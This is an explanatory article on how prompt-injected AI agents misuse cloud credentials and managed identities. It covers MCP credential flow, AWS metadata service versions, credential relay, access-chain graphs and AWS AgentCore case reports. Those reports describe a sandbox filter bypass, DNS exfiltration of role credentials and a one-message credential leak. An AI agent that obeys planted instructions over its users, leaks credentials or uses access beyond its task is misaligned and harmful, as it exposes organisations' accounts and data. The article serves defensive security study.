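# How prompt-injected AI agents misuse cloud credentials and managed identities

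## Cloud agents, their credentials and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools, read the results and continue toward a goal. Companies run agents in their accounts with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure to search logs, sort tickets, review code changes and repair broken services. This work requires access to other systems, so the agents hold credentials (keys or tokens that prove a right of access) or run under an identity that the cloud supplies. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker with no access to a cloud account can therefore use the access of an agent that has it.

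A language model only produces text and cannot act on other systems itself. The program around it, called the harness, executes the tool calls that the model writes, holds the permissions and handles the output. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), distinguishes agents from chatbots and older software by the fact that an agent acts on decisions a model makes while it runs, rather than on decisions a programmer fixed beforehand.

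### One request, and whose credential it carries

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. An MCP server often holds its own credentials for the systems behind its tools. The protocol's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month in total, according to the release post for its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

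Suppose an engineer asks an operations agent why a shop's checkout page was slow last night. The request passes through several components, and the credential changes along the way.

1. The engineer signs in to the agent's application and types the question. The credential here is the user's, and it goes no further than the application unless someone has built a way to pass it on.
2. The harness sends the question to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools. It presents an API key for the model provider, which opens nothing in the cloud account.
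3. The model answers with a tool call: the name of a log-search tool, the service and the hours to search. This is only text, and no credential travels with it.
4. The harness checks the call against whatever rules it has and passes it to the MCP server. If the server is a protected remote one, the harness presents an access token that lets it make requests on behalf of the user or another owner of the data.
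5. The MCP server calls the cloud's own interface for logs. Here it commonly presents its own credential, a stored key or the identity of the machine it runs on.
6. The cloud checks that last credential, returns the log lines, and the harness puts them in front of the model, which decides what to do next.

Step 4 is looser in practice than the list suggests. Under Model Context Protocol, authorization is optional, and local servers, which run on the same machine as the harness, should take their credentials from the environment. A local server may therefore use whatever keys are in a developer's settings. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is stricter for protected remote servers, which must check that a token was issued specifically for them. A token that the server could forward to the cloud would defeat this check, so the server needs a different credential for step 5 or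 must trade the first token for a second, a procedure called token exchange.

MCP had not fully standardised how the server should get that second credential when South and his co-authors wrote in October 2025, and they describe the usual solution as custom code. This matters because the cloud decides whether to allow the request at step 5. If the server's identity may read every log in the account and the engineer may read only those of one service, the cloud applies the server's wider permission, and it may receive no information about the engineer at all.

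Many agents skip MCP and run commands on a cloud machine, acting directly under the machine's identity. Others use a shared API key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures that put the share of organisations treating agents as identities in their own right at 21.9%, and the share running them on shared API keys at 45.6%. The figures are second-hand, and "treat as an identity" is open to interpretation, but shared keys are clearly not rare.

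### Managed identities

A stored key is a long string that a developer creates once and copies to wherever the software runs. It ends up in code, configuration files and backups, and it works until someone replaces it. Moving keys into a vault helps only partly, because the software then needs a credential for the vault, as Microsoft's *Explore managed identities* points out.

With a managed identity, a workload such as a virtual machine doesn't need a stored key. The cloud provider attaches an identity to the workload and supplies short-lived credentials on request. The term is Azure's, but here it also covers the equivalents in other clouds, such as the AWS execution role, whose permissions a running workload receives. Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* describes the steps in Azure. An administrator switches the identity on. Azure creates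 an account for it in the company's directory and gives the account's certificate to the metadata service, an address reachable only from inside the machine. The administrator then grants the account its permissions, for example to read one storage account. When a program on the machine needs a token, it asks the metadata service and names the service it will call. Azure uses the certificate to obtain the token from the directory and gives it to the program, which attaches it to its call.

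Neither the program nor any person sees the certificate. According to Microsoft, even administrators with privileged roles can't access the underlying credentials, so nobody can paste them into code by accident. The program does see the token, and three properties of the token determine how much harm an attacker who obtains it can do.

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. The program names the audience in its request and Azure writes it into the token, so the key vault should reject a token issued for the storage service. The scope is what the holder may do once the service accepts the token. In many systems the token lists this, but for an Azure managed identity it depends largely on the roles the administrator granted. Those roles can be as narrow as reading one container or as wide as managing a whole subscription. The lifetime is how long the token works. The sample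 in Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* shows 3,599 seconds, just under an hour.

The same sample labels the token "Bearer", which means it works for whoever presents it. The receiving service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and intended for that service, but does not check how the caller obtained it. The AWS metadata service instead issues a set of temporary keys that the holder uses to sign requests. These keys work at every AWS service the role may use, rather than just one. This mostly helps a thief, since one theft gives access to more services.

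A token's short lifetime also protects less than it seems to after a compromise. Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* warns that if an administrator deletes an identity, Azure's permission system will still accept tokens already issued to it until they expire. Azure also caches these tokens for around 24 hours and offers no way to force an early refresh, so a change of permissions can take hours to take effect.

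The larger weakness is that any code running on a virtual machine can request tokens from the metadata service, because, according to the same FAQ, the security boundary of a managed identity is the resource it belongs to. The service does not distinguish the company's billing program from a newly added script. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* gives the example of Alice, a user who has no permission on a storage account but is allowed to run code in an application whose identity has that permission. Through that code, Alice can read and write the storage account. Anyone who can steer an agent that executes commands on a cloud machine is in the same position as Alice.

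### The two versions of the AWS metadata service

A program on an AWS virtual machine can get the temporary credentials of the machine's role by sending an ordinary HTTP request to the first version of the metadata service. This exposes the credentials to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. For example, if a website on such a machine previews any link its visitors submit, a visitor can submit the metadata address. The server then fetches that address from inside the machine and includes the credentials in the preview.

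AWS added a second version of the metadata service in 2019. A program must now open a session with a PUT request, a less common type normally used to upload data. The service replies with a secret session token, which the program must send with every further request in a header, a labelled field alongside the address. According to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*, the session token lasts at most six hours, and the service rejects it on any other machine. The token only gives access to the metadata service. An attacker wants the role credentials that the service supplies, which by default do work on other machines.

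The extra step defeats simple SSRF because the attacker controls little more than the address being requested. The preview function sends ordinary fetches, so it cannot open a session or add the header. The service also refuses to open a session if the request carries the header that most proxies add when forwarding traffic, and by default the reply containing the session token cannot travel even one network hop beyond the machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* claims that this design stops "the vast majority" of SSRF vulnerabilities. It cites AWS's own analysis without giving figures, but the reasoning is sound. It also argues that a fixed header alone is weaker, because many SSRF flaws let the attacker set headers too. Azure's metadata service relies on a fixed header.

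These protections were not meant to stop code running on the machine. The service is intended for such code, and AWS's own software also opens a session, reads the token and asks for the credentials. How well the second version protects an agent therefore depends on the agent's tools. It will usually block a tool that can only fetch a web address, which resembles the preview function. A tool that runs shell commands or Python can make both requests, and the second version does nothing to stop it unless another barrier stands between the tool and the service. Researchers have questioned whether the sandboxes of AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, provide such a barrier. The hop limit can provide one for code in a container, though according to AWS's guide, operators may need to raise it for container services.

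The first version is also still available. InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of AWS machine would support only the second version unless customers switched the first back on. According to AWS's current guide, both can still be used by default unless the customer requires the second.

### Why a model follows planted text

Well-written software keeps commands separate from data. For example, it sends a database the query through one channel and a customer's name through another, so if the name contains a command, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the log lines returned in step 6 through a single channel, as one sequence of text, and computes its next output from all of it.

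Harnesses mark the source of each part of the model's input, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output. But models learn this preference from examples and have no equivalent of the database's rule that a name is never a command. Even a strong preference can therefore fail on phrasing that training did not cover.

Stripping out everything that looks like an instruction would not work either, because the agent's job requires it to act on legitimate ones, such as a restart request in a ticket or a configuration step in a runbook. Whether it should act on a given sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. South similarly points out that a click on a button is a clear and auditable grant of intent, while an agent has to work out from documents, images or a forwarded email thread how much authority it has received.

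The attack is "indirect" because the attacker writes text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent. This is often easy. Anyone can open an issue on a public code repository. Web servers commonly log the browser name that each visitor's software sends, and a visitor can set that name to any text. In the checkout example, a stranger who visited the shop last night could have left a sentence in the logs, which the model would read while answering the engineer's question.

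From there, the cloud's usual checks do not help much, because every request the agent makes carries a valid credential. Hartman stresses this point in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. He also promotes his own remedy, a broker that would issue credentials to agents, but the observation does not depend on it. Otsuka and colleagues reach the same conclusion about workload identity, which proves which process is calling but guarantees nothing about what the process will do next.

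### The confused deputy

Hartman's title borrows the term "confused deputy", which is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, although the user did not, so it wrote the debugging output there and destroyed the billing records.

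A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators widened the compiler's permissions for another purpose. He blamed the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Adding checks became unwieldy, and his last written version of the rules for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could only give it a capability they already had.

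The MCP server in step 5 can be a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it takes a request from one party and fulfils it with its own permissions. An agent under injection is a worse case because planted text can change the task itself, whereas Hardy's user could choose only a file name and the compiler still only compiled. The model's tool call in step 3 also carries no record of whether the engineer's question or a stranger's log entry prompted it, so the harness cannot simply apply the authority of the party responsible.

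### Credential relay and misuse in place

Credential relay is one of two ways a prompt-injected agent can serve an attacker. The agent obtains a credential and passes it to the attacker, a tool or another agent, which uses it to access another system. For example, suppose an agent that answers support tickets can also run commands on its cloud machine. An attacker submits a ticket that gets the agent to request a token from the metadata service and include it in its public reply. The attacker copies the token and uses it to call the storage service from a home computer until the token's one-hour lifetime ends.

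In misuse in place, the agent uses its own permissions to carry out the attacker's action, and no credential leaves the agent. For example, an agent reviews pull requests (proposed code changes) and has permission to change cloud settings. It reads a comment containing an attacker's instructions, follows them, and makes a private storage container public. The attacker then downloads the files without needing a credential.

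The ticket agent's token would have been less useful to an attacker with a shorter life or a narrower audience, and the storage service might have refused it if it only accepted calls from the company's network. Those limits would not have stopped the review agent, because its call came from the right machine with a fresh token and the correct audience. Stopping that call depends on whether the agent has permission to change the setting and whether anything checks the change before it takes effect. Some attacks use both methods. For example, an agent with permission to create access keys can create one and send it out, and the new key may keep working long after the agent's own token has expired.

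## Threat analysis: routes from an injected instruction to a further system

"Credential relay" has no settled definition for AI agents, and people use "relay" for nearly opposite things. In *Phishing the agent*, Okta testers had an agent fetch a Wi-Fi password from a Mac's password store and "relay it to an attacker" through a chat bot. WorkOS's *Keeping credentials out of an AI agent's context with Relay* (2026) advertises a product that keeps credentials away from agents by adding the token to a request only after the request leaves the agent.

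Here, a relay is complete only when the credential is used to access a further system, so a key that an agent copies into a log nobody reads doesn't count.

### Four routes

All four routes below begin with indirect prompt injection. Their other preconditions depend on how the agent's authority reaches the attacker's target.

In the simplest case, misuse in place, the agent uses its own role for the attacker. This works only if the role permits the harmful action, the agent has a tool that can perform it, and nothing blocks the call before it runs. The agent needs no connection to the outside world. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for hiding keys from the model but concedes that this doesn't prevent misuse in place.

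*Conflux* (2026) defines such an action as privilege escalation if anyone whose input influenced it lacked permission to perform it at that moment. In the earlier example of the review agent, the developer who started the review may have the right to make the storage container public, but whoever planted the comment does not, so the action is an escalation. The definition's main attraction is that nobody has to decide whether the comment was an injection. The hard part is listing everyone who influenced the action. A shopper whose failed payments fill a log also influences an agent's decision to restart the payment service, but has no right to restart it, so the definition, taken literally, covers that harmless restart too.

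An agent can also fetch a temporary token from the metadata service and send it to the attacker, as the ticket agent did in the earlier example. This requires a machine with a managed identity, a tool that can make a valid request to the metadata service, and a way to send data out. The target service must also accept the token from the attacker's computer. The token gives the attacker no permission that the agent lacked, but the attacker's calls no longer pass through the model or the harness's checks, and a script can make thousands of them within the hour.

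*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a variant that does not require the model to follow an injected instruction. When an MCP client sets up a login, it fetches web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply the address of the metadata service, and the client then retrieves the machine's credentials. The scenario does not explain how the attacker then gets the credentials from the client. Version 2 of AWS's metadata service would also refuse a plain fetch.

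A stored secret can let the attacker reach further systems, because it may belong to a different identity with permissions the agent lacks. The agent must be able to read the secret from an environment variable, a configuration file or a vault its role can access, and the secret must work for whoever presents it. The agent can then use the secret directly or send it out. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that MCP has no rules for storing or governing the credentials its tools use.

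*Agent Authenticator* (2026) reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and finds a common pattern. The credentials were in the agent's environment, had broad permissions, worked when copied elsewhere, and were protected only by controls running inside the agent. The paper proposes hardware-bound credentials, the natural remedy for keys that can be copied. Five incidents are too few to show how typical the pattern is.

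Finally, an agent can pass a task or a token to a server or another agent with more authority. This works only if the receiver's permissions cover the attacker's goal and it accepts the request without checking where it originated. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a new text message. The message contains a request to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, and the text-message agent forwards it. No credential moves, so this is misuse in place through a second agent. It would be a relay if the first agent also handed over a token. Proposals such as the Agent Identity Protocol try to give the receiver a reliable record of who made the original request.

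### Access chains as a graph

An attacker can combine several of these routes, so a review of the agent's own permissions may miss most of what the attacker could reach. A directed graph helps find the rest. Each node is an identity or a system, and an arrow from one node to another means that access to the first gives authority at the second. The reachable set of a node contains every node an attacker can reach from it by following arrows. An analyst can compute this set by starting with the node, adding everything its arrows point to, and repeating this for each newly added node until there are no new nodes to add.

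Take an invented company whose support agent reads tickets from the public. An administrator let the agent's role read a vault, because the agent needs one password from it. The vault also holds a secret that starts the company's build pipeline, which turns source code into running software. The pipeline has its own role, and that role controls the company's storage. Nobody gave the agent any permission on storage, but storage is in its reachable set:

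ticket agent → vault → build pipeline → storage

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planted ticket gets the agent to read the secret and send it out with probability 0.6. The secret then starts the pipeline with probability 0.9, since someone may have replaced it, and the attacker successfully uses the pipeline's role to attack storage with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. If the attempts are also independent, an attacker who submits ten tickets succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.96.

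The company could switch to a model that obeys injected instructions a tenth as often. The first step would then have probability 0.06 and the whole chain 0.027, but the probability that at least one attack succeeds would still be 0.24 with ten tickets and about 0.94 with a hundred. If the administrator instead moves the pipeline's secret to a vault the agent cannot open, the chain's probability is zero regardless of the model's behavior or the number of tickets.

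Removing a connection shown by an arrow in the administrators' diagram blocks access to storage only if every path to storage uses that connection. A copy of the secret in a configuration file on the agent's machine would provide another path. Administrators also have to know about the connections, and their diagram would omit a copy they had forgotten.

Some defence papers use the same reasoning. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a user asks an agent to invite a collaborator to a code repository, and an attacker plants instructions in four places to make the agent install a key for remote login. The repetition makes the model more likely to obey, but the attack still needs file-writing tools that the user's task does not include, and the defence blocks them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that injection cannot make an agent steal data if the infrastructure forbids the combination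 of actions that the theft requires. The paper leaves open the misuse of a single permitted action. In the graph, such misuse is a chain with one arrow, which an administrator often can't remove without preventing the agent from doing its job.

Simple arrows in an attack graph can also exaggerate what an attacker can reach. For example, a pipeline might require both the secret and a connection from the company's network. *ATAG* (2025), a method for generating attack graphs of agent applications, handles such cases with rules that combine conditions. One rule marks an agent as open to "excessive agency" only if the agent before it is vulnerable to injection, malicious external interactions can jailbreak its own model, and it has internet access.

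### Are the steps and attempts independent?

The figure of 0.96 assumes that the ten attempts are independent, and they probably aren't. Independence is most plausible for the model's own step, because a model's output is partly random. Mostafavi (2026) notes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that identical states can lead to very different tool calls, so a ticket that fails once may work the next time.

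But an expired secret stays expired across all ten tickets, and the pipeline's role doesn't change between them either. If the last two steps depend only on fixed facts about the company, more tickets only give the model more chances to follow the injected instruction. It will almost certainly do so at least once in ten attempts, so the chain's probability of success is about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than half the earlier answer. Further tickets barely raise it. An attacker who learns from failures could do better by rewriting the text, while a defender who notices the first ticket could stop the series.

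The steps within one attempt can also depend on each other. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that threats to agents compound because the same untrusted content can steer both an agent's tool use and what it stores in memory. In the example, a second agent might operate the pipeline and read the same planted text. If both agents run on the same model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

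Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. It can give the wrong answer if each probability comes from a separate test. If three steps tested separately succeed at rates of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0, if they never succeed together, to 0.5, if the last step succeeds only when the others do. Removing a necessary arrow reduces the probability to zero either way.

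### Weaknesses in the protocol between agents and tools

Much published threat analysis is about which routes exist from an injected instruction to a further system. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) looked for such routes in version 1.0 of the MCP specification, from December 2024, and reported three weaknesses. They assume an attacker who controls one of several servers connected to an agent, or can plant content that a server retrieves, but cannot change the model or its host application.

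- Missing capability attestation: a server declares its own capabilities when it connects, and nothing verifies the declaration. A server that declared only readable documents can later make more powerful requests.
- Unauthenticated sampling: in sampling, a server asks the host to run the model on text that the server supplies. The server may label this text as the user's. None of the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users the difference.
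- Implicit trust propagation: the model reads replies from all connected servers together, without a record of which server sent what. A reply from one server can therefore cause a call to another.

Implicit trust propagation matters most for cloud agents. In the graph, it adds an arrow from each server to the authority of every other server on the same agent. A legitimate ticket server that returns a ticket planted by the attacker has the same effect as a malicious server.

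Maloyan and Namiot claim that better implementations alone cannot fix these weaknesses, but this is doubtful for sampling. They acknowledge that a host could warn users about text from a server, and reply that the specification doesn't require it to. That is a good argument for requiring such warnings, but a careful host can already provide them.

The paper makes a stronger case on trust propagation, and it acknowledges that MCP lets tools work together by design. In its tests, forbidding all flow between servers cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected goal) from 61.3% to 8.7%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

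To measure what MCP adds, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios, mostly adapted from two existing benchmarks, on three models from 2024. They compared tools connected through MCP with the same tools connected by direct function calls. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases with MCP and 26.4% without. With five servers, one of them malicious, the rate reached 78.3%. More connections plausibly help the attacker, but several of the figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the increase from MCP as 23–41%. These are percentage points, and the smallest increase in the results is 16.6. They also propose a protocol extension that by default asks the user before data passes between servers, and report a cross-server attack rate of 8.7% with it. Elsewhere they give 31.7% for asking the user, and 8.7% only for forbidding the transfer.

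The extension adds signed certificates and messages that prove which server sent a message, but not that the content of a ticket is trustworthy. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining attacks to content that a server had legitimately retrieved.

### How far attacks have travelled

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare prompt injection with malware, which usually works in stages. They distinguish seven:

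1. Initial access: the planted text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid, also called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected instructions have the model find out which files, tools and agents are available.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive in memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions over time.
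6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. Action on objective: the attack does its damage, such as stealing data.

"Privilege escalation" here refers to what a model is willing to do, not to cloud permissions. An attack on a cloud agent may not need it, because reading a secret from a vault can be ordinary work for the agent. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip or merge stages. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of harm. For example, the hypothetical ticket attack could reach the company's storage with only initial access, lateral movement and action on objective.

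Lateral movement is the stage closest to an access chain. In a collection of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, Brodt and colleagues found it in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 onwards. No case had more than five stages. They conclude that attacks used to have two or three stages and now routinely have four or more, but their counts of these longer attacks are inconsistent. The count is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while the breakdown by period adds up to 22.

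The trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that are longer or more unusual than earlier ones. The collection shows that lateral movement works against a range of real products, but it can't show that a growing share of attacks involve it.

Their cases do support one feature of the graph, that the model may matter only at the start of a chain. In some attacks, such as one on the coding agent Devin, the injected text got the agent to run code, and the attacker then installed conventional malware. After that, the attacker no longer needed the model, so defences that monitor only the model would have missed the rest of the attack.

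### Catalogues of threats, and what they cannot count

In MCP-38, Shen and colleagues aimed to cover the whole protocol. At each point where users, clients, messages and servers meet, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the candidate threats with existing lists and kept those with evidence of a successful attack in a laboratory or in production. The resulting 38 threats include counterparts to all four routes. They also compared the catalogue with five MCP security products, which, according to their table, cover few of the entries relevant here.

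| Route | Closest entries in MCP-38 | Products listed as covering them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its own role | Confused deputy (MCP-04), excessive permissions (MCP-05) | One for MCP-04, none for MCP-05 |
| It fetches a temporary token | Web vulnerabilities, including requests to the metadata service (MCP-09) | None |
| It reads a stored secret | Credential theft (MCP-02) | None |
| It passes on a task or token | Multi-agent context hijacking (MCP-36) | None |

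Shen and colleagues write that the five products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but the table lists only ten distinct threats. They also state that every entry corresponds to a demonstrated attack, yet for some entries, such as approval dialogs that mislead users, the only primary source in their table is a risk list from OWASP, a software security foundation.

Even a perfect catalogue of possible attacks would not show how often a route succeeds in practice. Calculating that rate requires dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts or deployed agents, and a catalogue contains neither number. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) assesses the likelihood of twelve risks across MCP and three other protocols, but the assessment is qualitative, so a rating of "high" cannot replace the invented 0.6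 in the ticket example.

Not every path that an analysis finds works in practice. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examines 12 agent harnesses and reports 1,761 candidate paths by which text could move from a less trusted part of the model's input to a more trusted one, or affect a wider scope. When the researchers tried attacks, some never reached the model. Some sources had carried a short test string but could not carry a full instruction, and others loaded only under certain conditions.

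## Case reports: agent platforms run by cloud providers

Cloud providers also run agents for their customers, and they decide how an agent gets its credentials, what a default role permits and what a sandbox blocks. One decision can therefore create the same access path for every customer who accepts the default. Security researchers have repeatedly examined these decisions on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS previewed in July 2025 and released worldwide late that year.

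AgentCore offers four places where code can run. The Runtime hosts an agent written by the customer. The AgentCore Harness is a ready-made agent loop that AWS manages on top of the Runtime. The Code Interpreter executes code, often code that a model has just written, and the Browser lets an agent operate web pages. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, found that all four run in small virtual machines, and that a metadata service inside each machine supplies temporary keys for the execution role to any code that requests them. The Runtime and the Harness always have a role. Customers can create a Code Interpreter or a Browser without one, in which case there are no credentials to take.

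Some attacks on this design begin with text that a model reads. Others require a cloud permission that the attacker already holds, or a flaw in AWS's code, and several of those do not involve the model at all. They are still relevant because they show what an agent could reach if planted text steered it, although they are not evidence that text can do so.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, which appeared soon after the preview, describes the earliest of these findings, which requires a cloud permission to exploit. If a customer creates a custom Code Interpreter and gives it a role, anyone with permission to open a session and submit code can act with that role, whatever their own permissions are. People and ordinary programs can call the interpreter, although AWS presents it as a tool for agents. They can use its access just as Alice, in Microsoft's example,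 could reach a storage account by running code in an application that had access.

Administrators usually protect a sensitive AWS resource with a resource policy, which is attached to the resource and lists who may use it. AgentCore did not support these policies when Sonrai tested it. The remaining central control was a rule for the company's whole AWS organisation, which most developers who create interpreters are not allowed to set.

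AWS described the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access", but Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that the researcher could still read cloud storage from inside the sandbox, though not reach most other AWS services. The storage calls went through AWS's normal interface, so the role's credentials had to be somewhere in the sandbox. They were available from the metadata service. AWS's filter rejected any submitted code containing the service's address or part of its path, but code that assembled the address from fragments got through.

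The interpreter returned the credentials to the caller as ordinary program output. The researcher then used them from outside the sandbox to call a service the sandbox had blocked. The network restriction limited where code in the sandbox could connect, but it did not stop the credentials from working outside the sandbox.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the roles they attach. It also published a documentation page explaining the exposure. The reply is partly fair, because code that reads storage under a role needs the role's credentials, and ordinary AWS machines have worked this way for years. The filter is harder to reconcile with that reply, because AWS would have had little reason to block requests it considered harmless.

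### Name lookups as a way out

Sonrai's caller got the credentials out through the interpreter's normal output. An attacker who has only planted text usually can't see that output, so they need another way to get the stolen data out. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one and reported it to AWS on 17 November 2025.

Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. If no nearby server has the answer, the query goes to the server responsible for that name. Anyone who owns a domain can run its server and record every query it receives.

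Unit 42 noticed that the sandbox's metadata service supplied an address for uploading log files to AWS storage, and inferred that the sandbox had some connection to the outside. From inside the sandbox, the researchers successfully looked up an AWS address in DNS, then that of an unrelated public website, even though the sandbox blocked direct connections to the website. They then added data to the front of a domain name they controlled and looked up the combined name, which sent the data to their server in the DNS query. The server's replies could carry instructions back into the sandbox, so an attacker would have a slow two-way channel.

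The published proof of concept sent a placeholder word, but role credentials are also text, and a program could split them across a series of lookups. Unit 42 argues that the sandbox label made this worse because customers who trust it attach roles they would never give to an interpreter with internet access. That is plausible, but Unit 42 gives no figures for how often customers do so.

Unit 42 started by running its own code in the interpreter. BeyondTrust demonstrated the same channel, but its attack begins a step earlier, with instructions planted in a CSV file, a format that people routinely ask agents to analyse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. This is the clearest case of indirect prompt injection among the AgentCore demonstrations, because an innocent user uploads the file and the attacker needs neither an account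 nor a conversation with the agent.

According to BeyondTrust's timeline, AWS deployed a fix, rolled it back, decided against another one and changed the documentation instead. In the new text, AWS acknowledged that the sandbox can reach storage and perform lookups. When BeyondTrust published on 16 March 2026, AWS was calling the behaviour intended functionality and recommending that customers who need full isolation run the interpreter in a private network with a filter on lookups. AWS closed the channel on 15 April, according to the same timeline.

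A test on the personal blog haitmg.pl is consistent with that. From inside the sandbox, lookups of two public websites failed, while lookups of four AWS services succeeded. The metadata service refused a plain request but answered a request for a session token, so code in the sandbox could probably still obtain the role's credentials, though it would have fewer ways to send them out. The test covers one account in one region.

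### A default role with access to every other agent

The role behind an agent's credentials determines what an attacker can do with them, and many developers do not write that role themselves. AWS offers a starter toolkit that deploys an agent with a single command and creates its memory storage, software image and execution role. Unit 42 examined this role in a second report, which SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates to 8 April 2026.

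AWS permissions name both an action and the resources it applies to. The toolkit's role used a wildcard for the resources, so permissions that the agent needed for its own parts extended to everyone else's:

- Memory: the agent could read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account, provided that it knew the memory's identifier.
- Software images: it could download any image in the account's registry, including those of programs unrelated to AgentCore.
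- Code interpreters: it could run code in any of them, and each may have a role of its own with permissions that the agent lacks.
- Other agents: it could start any of them with a request of its choosing.

The identifier in the first item ends in a random string that an attacker would struggle to guess, but the toolkit left the identifier in a file inside the agent's image, and the role could download that image. An attacker who controlled a harmless internal helper could download the image of a more valuable agent, find the identifier, and read or rewrite that agent's memory. Rewriting is more worrying because an agent treats its memory as its own record of past conversations, so a false entry could steer it long after the helper's credentials had expired.

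Each step in this access chain is an ordinary, permitted request. Unit 42 demonstrated the steps through images and memory, but it assumed the agent was already compromised and did not show how an attacker would compromise it. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports reproducing all four paths, though Mitigant sells the attack simulations it used.

AWS agreed with the description of the role. It told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have a flat permission structure and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to the documentation. A warning is a weak remedy for a default, because people use a starter toolkit to avoid writing permissions by hand. An agent that works in testing will work just as well in production with the same role, so no error prompts anyone to look for the missing restriction. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reported that AWS has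 since announced a service that gives every agent a verifiable identity.

### One chat message

Unit 42 also found a weakness in the Runtime. Its metadata service answered plain requests, as the first version of AWS's did. An agent with no tool for running code could therefore still leak its role's credentials through a tool that fetches web addresses.

Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, combined this weakness with a broad default role to build a complete attack, which it reported to AWS in December 2025 and published on 8 October 2026. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) says the attack starts with a conversation with one publicly accessible agent. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), the agent was built with Strands, an open-source kit for writing agents, and had the kit's web tool. A single message got the agent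 to fetch the metadata service's address and reveal the credentials. The attacker could then use them from outside to reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, along with the agents' source code, private conversations, memories and stored API keys.

This is a complete credential relay, but it begins with direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the agent's user. The attacker can type the instruction into the chat and read the credentials in the reply. If the same instruction were in a document that an employee asked the agent to summarise, the credentials would appear in the employee's window. The planted text would also have to get the agent to send them to the attacker, an extra step that could fail.

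Cornelißen thinks only the first step is new and the rest follows a pattern that cloud teams have known for years. That seems right, and it explains why AWS could break the attack chain in two places without changing the model.

AWS first changed AgentCore's metadata service. According to Unit 42, AWS launched all newly deployed agents with only the second version from 14 February 2026, and gave owners of older agents a way to switch off the first version themselves. New tools also got only the second version in accounts that had never used AgentCore's virtual machines, but in other accounts the Browser and Code Interpreter kept both. This change was narrower than SC Media's report that AgentCore used the second version exclusively by February 2026. If the owner of an agent from 2025 has done nothing, its metadata service may still answer plain requests.

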